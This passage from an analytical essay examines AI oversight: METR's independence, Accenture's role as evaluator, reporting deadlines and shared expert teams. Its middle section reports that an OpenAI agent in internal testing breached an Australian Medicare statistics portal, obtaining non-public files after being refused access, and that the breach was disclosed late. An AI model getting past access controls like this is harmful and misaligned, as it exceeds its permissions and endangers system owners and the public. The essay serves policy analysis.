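METR's independence is also disputed. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, but AI companies give it free use of their models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the newsletter writer SE Gyges argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic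 can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

Anthropic has since improved the terms. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported that the company announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. This answers part of Gyges's objection, written a month earlier, but the arrangement is still voluntary for Anthropic.

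Other evaluators may be less independent than METR. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with an AI company should assess it.

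A voluntary review can therefore find weak arguments and overlooked evidence, but it can't establish that the company handed over everything relevant or make the company change anything.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The government learned of the breach in September. The agent was researching medical spending in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It obtained non-public files after the system had refused it access. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

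Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out as a timeline, show where the time went.

| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team records the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI notifies Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Prime minister's office and national cyber officials find out | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

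OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of past test and training runs. It attributed the weeks of delay that followed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, during that delay, on 1 September, and did not report the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

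When the company did notify the government, it wrote to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep, and confirmed the fault on 15 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which was set up to understand AI risks, was among the bodies that did not hear about the incident for nine days. The institute can do little about an incident while another agency is still triaging it.

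Jose and Thomas (2026) reported in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "obviously unacceptable" and criticised the delay. He said investigators would examine why the government's systems had missed it. A task force is considering whether OpenAI committed an offence and whether the law is adequate, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion.

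Chiodo has a point, but a law against intrusion works only if somebody discovers the intrusion, and in this case only the organisation responsible for it discovered it.

### Can institutions change quickly enough?

Some researchers think strengthening institutions matters more than controlling the models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will determine how quickly AI affects society. They think institutions keep society stable in the meantime, but need serious reform to continue doing so.

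They also want a broad set of defences against AI risks, of which alignment is only one. They think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so making the best-known ones safe isn't enough. The Medicare breach illustrates this. Better intrusion detection at Services Australia would have helped against any company's agent, and against criminals who would never have sent an email.

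Kapoor and colleagues disagree both with people who treat institutions as fixed and with those who expect AI to displace them. Their example is drug development, where AI may find promising medicines quickly but clinical trials still take years. They ask whether trials could be made faster and more efficient. An oversight body could ask the same about its audits.

Institutions may change more slowly than AI deployment. The political scientist Ian Bremmer warns in GZERO Media's *How AI is changing what it means to be human* that governments, companies and schools are struggling to keep pace. Governments' own track record is stronger evidence. The number of AI uses that US federal agencies listed roughly doubled in a year, while the EU postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to the end of 2027. If an agency's AI uses doubled every year and its watchdog's staff grew by 10 percent a year,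 each investigator would have about six times as many uses to cover after three years.

In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI spreads slowly where safety matters. Nevada's delays over accuracy fit that view. But an agency can buy a drafting tool in one budget round, while building an office that can audit the tool takes years of hiring. Institutional delays may therefore slow oversight more than they slow the use of AI.

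The consultant Mark Neely acknowledges in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (2026) that organisations which redesign their procedures quickly can break controls they later wish they had kept. But he argues that waiting also has consequences, because AI tools arrive anyway and people then use them according to old habits.

The reply weakens confidence that reform will arrive in time, though it doesn't refute the case for reform. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and governments can easily do this with their own systems. For example, a benefits agency could agree not to use a new model until its watchdog had the staff to audit it.

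### Licences, reports and shared experts

Three reforms would each supply something that existing bodies lack. Licensing would mainly improve the independence of private evaluators. A licence could require technical competence and bar firms from assessing companies they do other business with, which would probably rule out an arrangement like Accenture's. But a strict rule on personal ties might exclude many of the people who know the most about these models, because they have worked or lived alongside AI company staff. A licence also would not give evaluators the right to enter a company unless the law added one.

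Anthropic circulated a draft bill for Congress that would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the draft because it seemed to set a very high bar before the government could block a model, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If the bar is too high for the government to act on an evaluator's warning, the warning is less useful.

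Mandatory incident reports would improve access, and governments could introduce them sooner than they could train a new profession. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A five-day limit in Australia, counted from 12 August, would have brought OpenAI's notice forward by 24 days. The AI Act's general limit of 15 days for serious incidents involving high-risk systems would have brought it forward by 14 days. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the incident.

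A duty to report can even discourage companies from looking for anything to report. OpenAI had something to disclose because it reviewed its old test runs, and a company that never did so could truthfully report nothing. Lawmakers could address this by requiring regular searches and reducing penalties for companies that report promptly.

The definition of an incident also matters. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but defines them mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. A breach that exposed health statistics and file names would probably not qualify. A much wider definition would cover such breaches but could overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports, as happened to the maintainers of curl.

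Shared teams of experts would address the shortage of technical staff. Suppose each of the EU's 27 countries employs four AI specialists, and a proper inspection takes six people two months. No country could carry out an inspection alone, but if they pooled all 108 specialists, they could run 18 inspections at once. The AI Act already provides for a panel of independent scientists to advise the AI Office and help national authorities. American states could also share experts to inspect benefits software, since many of them are likely to buy similar tools.

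Governments that share a team can also all miss the same problem, and officials in each country would still need to know their own law and how their offices work. But a shared team would help governments use incident reports, because someone has to judge which ones are urgent. The law would need to specify who does this and how to reach them at any hour. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, and the security team did not see it until Friday afternoon.
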